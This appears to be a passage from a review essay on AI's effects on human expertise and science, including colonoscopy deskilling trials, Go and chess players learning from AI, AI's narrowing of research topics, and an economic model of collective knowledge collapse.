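*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct study of deskilling in clinicians. A more recent Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), also tested for deskilling directly but got a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm wide.

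| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They still found more afterwards than in the first period, but that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

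The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian study's margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The Polish study's runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. A fall of two to five points would fit both, although they measured slightly different things.

There is also some evidence that AI can help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later procedures than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal.

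Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection rises 8.1 points when doctors use AI and falls 6 points when they don't, patients benefit overall once doctors use AI in more than about 43% of procedures. This reasoning works less well for research, because a scientist checking an AI system's results needs skill most when the AI is wrong, which is also when its help is least useful.

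### What Go and chess players learned from AI

The best evidence that people can learn from superhuman AI comes from Go, a board game in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than new moves had been before.

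Choi and colleagues examined about 750,000 professional moves from the years around the first public release of such a program. They found that players made fewer mistakes and their worst mistakes became less serious. The improvement was largest early in the game and among younger players. Openings are the easiest part to memorise, so some of the gain may come from copying the program without understanding why its moves work.

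A 2025 study by Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched its internal calculations for strategic ideas that human players seemed not to use, and kept those that another AI program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these ideas and then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and all four did better when they tried new positions.

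The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from practice. But the result is evidence against the view that a superhuman system's knowledge must be beyond human understanding. The grandmasters learned from examples, without an explanation in words.

Go players may have learned more than the programmers because they had a stronger reason to. A professional who consults a Go program at home still has to play the tournament without it. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them all the same amount, so the programmers gained nothing by learning more than the task required. STOC requires authors to explain their papers on video, which gives mathematicians and computer scientists a small incentive like the players'.

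### Whether AI narrows research

Even if individual scientists keep their skills, they may use them on fewer subjects. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

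Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, while others took 8.7. As in the preprint study by Kusumegi and colleagues, productive people are more likely to be counted as AI users, which could explain part of the gap. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they could not fully establish cause and effect.

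To measure the range of topics, they used software that represents each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and calculated how widely batches of papers were spread. AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than other papers, and their range was narrower in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. AI research was concentrated where data were plentiful, similar to the streetlight effect in the study that Tranchero worked on.

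These figures compare AI papers with other papers, so they don't show that AI has narrowed science as a whole, though people often quote them as proof that it has. Only about 75 of every 10,000 papers in the study used AI, and a narrow range of topics among those 75 is weak evidence about the rest. Science would narrow if AI drew researchers away from other subjects, and the career rewards give them a reason to move. Most of the AI papers also used older methods, such as image classifiers, so the findings may not apply to language models.

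Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a shift in the opposite direction when they studied a single AI system, AlphaFold. After its predicted protein structures became available in 2021, basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. AlphaFold drew researchers towards neglected subjects by supplying data where there were none. Biologists also continued to determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, so in this case AI did not replace the work through which they learn.

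### How shared knowledge could collapse

AI could help each person make better decisions while reducing what people know collectively. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built an economic model of how this might happen. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and which symptoms the patient has.

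People who work through their own cases learn both kinds of knowledge, and what they learn about the world in general becomes available to everyone who comes later. But they make the effort mainly to solve their own problem. When AI gives good advice on the particular case, they sensibly study less, and so they add less to general knowledge. In simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge in the next period is

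1 ÷ (1 ÷ (K + E) + d)

- K is the present stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the state of the world.
- E is what people add through their own learning.
- d is how much the world changes between periods, for instance because new diseases appear. Change makes old knowledge less useful.

If K is 4, E is 1 and d is 0.05 (invented numbers), the next period's stock is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05), which is again 4, so people learn just enough to keep up with change. If AI advice halves E to 0.5, the stock falls to about 3.7 in the next period and settles at about 2.9. In the full model it falls further, because people make less effort when they have less general knowledge to make it worthwhile, and that reduces knowledge again. For example, a doctor gains little by studying a patient's symptoms closely if nobody understands the disease.

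Whether this decline continues until no knowledge is left depends on how strongly people respond to the rewards for learning. A complete collapse is possible if a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%. The threshold is 4% because, when very little knowledge remains, each halving of the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. With a 6% response, people's actual effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so the decline continues. With a 2% response, their effort falls only by half, and knowledge recovers.

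More accurate AI reduces shared knowledge even where that knowledge does not collapse. In the long run, people benefit from greater AI accuracy only up to a certain level. Beyond that level, more accuracy makes them worse off, because each improvement in the advice helps less while the loss of shared knowledge hurts more.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured how strongly learning responds to its rewards. A response of 4% would be large, because economists usually estimate that a 1% change in wages changes working hours by less than 1%. However, people may give up optional study more readily than paid work.

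### What would prevent a collapse

In the model, better sharing of what people learn always raises the stock of knowledge and lets society use more accurate AI without a collapse, but with diminishing returns. Once sharing is extensive, each further tenfold increase raises the safe level of AI accuracy by about the same amount. Professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, also help because they stop effort from falling too far.

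Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a government that deliberately makes AI advice less accurate. It would suppress the advice until general knowledge recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* describes this policy as politically infeasible. The policy would also give today's patients worse advice for the sake of future patients, a sacrifice that better sharing does not require.

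The basic model assumes that AI does not discover general knowledge, which is untrue of mathematics in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, and mention formal proof as a field where AI can produce new results because a machine can check them. In that version, knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still makes people learn less. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each generation makes its choices and disappears, so there are no older experts to teach younger ones.

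The model is probably also too optimistic in assuming that each generation receives the whole stock of general knowledge without effort and can use it at once, because people need prior knowledge to make sense of new results. The model would count a machine-checked proof that nobody has read as general knowledge, so it cannot represent a world in which people still have results but no longer understand them.

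Some evidence supports the first step in the process. Public knowledge sharing fell by 25% on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that attributes the decline to people asking AI instead. When a programmer gets an answer privately, there is no public answer for others to find. The decline does not show that programmers as a group know less.

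*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a related model of AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and also influence them. If such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems trained on a particular topic or community do better than a single system for everyone, which is a reason for scientific fields to keep some tools of their own.

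### The dispute over understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that scientists could also lose understanding without noticing. A scientist who can predict something with AI may think she can explain it. A research group may believe it is considering every possible hypothesis when it is considering only those its AI tools can test. Scientists may also treat AI as objective and forget that its data and design reflect particular points of view. They fear that a few methods and questions will come to dominate, making science more prone to error and less inventive.

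Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how such an illusion could develop during a project. A researcher who discusses an idea with an AI system for weeks becomes familiar with its reasoning and can mistake that familiarity for understanding.

Some philosophers answered part of this worry before language models became common. In 1985 John Hardwig pointed out that physicists already published papers with 99 authors, none of whom could have checked all the work. They had good reason to believe the results because they had good reason to trust each other. Mathematicians have also relied on computers since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map.

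Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that people can gain understanding from a model whose inner workings they cannot follow, provided there is enough evidence connecting the model to the thing it describes. On this view, a doctor can learn from an AI system that recognises skin cancer without knowing how it does so, as long as other research supports a link between the features it uses and the disease. In 2023, Eamon Duede made a similar point about discovery, arguing that it makes little difference how an AI system arrived at an idea if scientists then confirm the idea by ordinary means.

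These replies are convincing about many uses of AI, but like Timothy Nguyen's defence of relying on undigested theorems, they are weaker for AI-generated results, because there may be no expert to ask. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, adds that earlier software took over calculation, data collection and text analysis, while people still did the reasoning. AI systems that plan a study and interpret its results now do some of that reasoning too. Duede's argument also applies less well when the same AI system both suggests an idea and tests it.

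### What a reliable but unexplained result lacks

People can use a result they cannot explain, as they did with aspirin. Bayer began selling the drug in 1899, and patients benefited from it for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. In 1971 John Vane showed that it stops the body from making substances called prostaglandins, which explained why it both relieved pain and damaged the stomach. Related research explained how small doses prevent blood clots, which supported its use against heart attacks.

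Patients could get rid of a headache without knowing how the drug worked, but researchers needed that explanation to predict side effects and look for new uses. A scientist who knows that a result is reliable but not why can rely on it only under the conditions in which people have tested it, and may not know when those conditions no longer apply.

AI could also provide some of this. A system that discovered a drug might correctly predict its side effects and suggest other diseases to try it on, which would reduce the practical loss. But people with no independent grasp of the subject would have to judge those predictions by the system's record, which would be a poor guide to an unfamiliar problem. Reliable predictions also would not replace understanding for people who value it for its own sake, as the Fields medallists do.

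The lack of an explanation may be temporary in many cases. Mathematicians produced readable versions of the 3-SAT proof within days, and the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. Both required outstanding experts who wanted to understand the result, and the supply of such experts depends on how the next generation learns.

### From students, doctors and players to scientists

None of these experiments measured the ability to judge research. Spotting a polyp depends largely on attention and visual skill, whereas evaluating a paper requires knowing what could have gone wrong. The programming trial lasted about an hour, while a doctoral student has years to make up for a poor start or fall further behind. Kim and colleagues say it is also still unclear whether AI affects the expertise of peer reviewers.

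The programming trial probably applies best to a scientist who has to learn a new method quickly, because both the scientist and the trial's participants want a finished piece of work, and learning is a by-product. The findings on Go are most relevant to mathematics and programming, where people can get fast and accurate feedback on their own attempts. A medical researcher may wait years to find out whether a judgement was right, and AI cannot supply that feedback in the meantime.

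Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains why the evidence is incomplete. AI companies have records of how millions of people use their systems, but not of whether those people could do the work alone. Experiments can measure unaided ability, but only for small groups in particular settings. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population. She proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their ability, and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation.

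Such a test for scientists could resemble the one the *BMJ* gave its reviewers. Universities could randomly assign doctoral students either to have AI carry out their analyses or to have it comment on analyses they did themselves. A year later, the students would search papers from their field for planted errors, without using AI. If the students whose analyses were done by AI found fewer errors, that would be direct evidence that people who delegate research become worse at checking it.

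Supervisors can act before the results are in. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that a student write a first summary of the literature, compare it with one from an AI system and then defend the choice of sources and assumptions. The student has to think before getting the AI's help, and the supervisor can see what the student understands. Zhang expects a "pedagogical crisis" in graduate training, since students may hand over to AI the tasks they used to learn from.

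Some students may not get the chance to do those tasks. Hao and colleagues found that teams averaged 1.99 junior scientists on papers that used AI and 2.89 on other papers, while the number of senior scientists differed much less. Projects that suit AI may need fewer people, so the difference does not prove that AI replaced anyone. But if laboratories hire fewer juniors because AI does their work, better tutoring will not help the people they don't hire.
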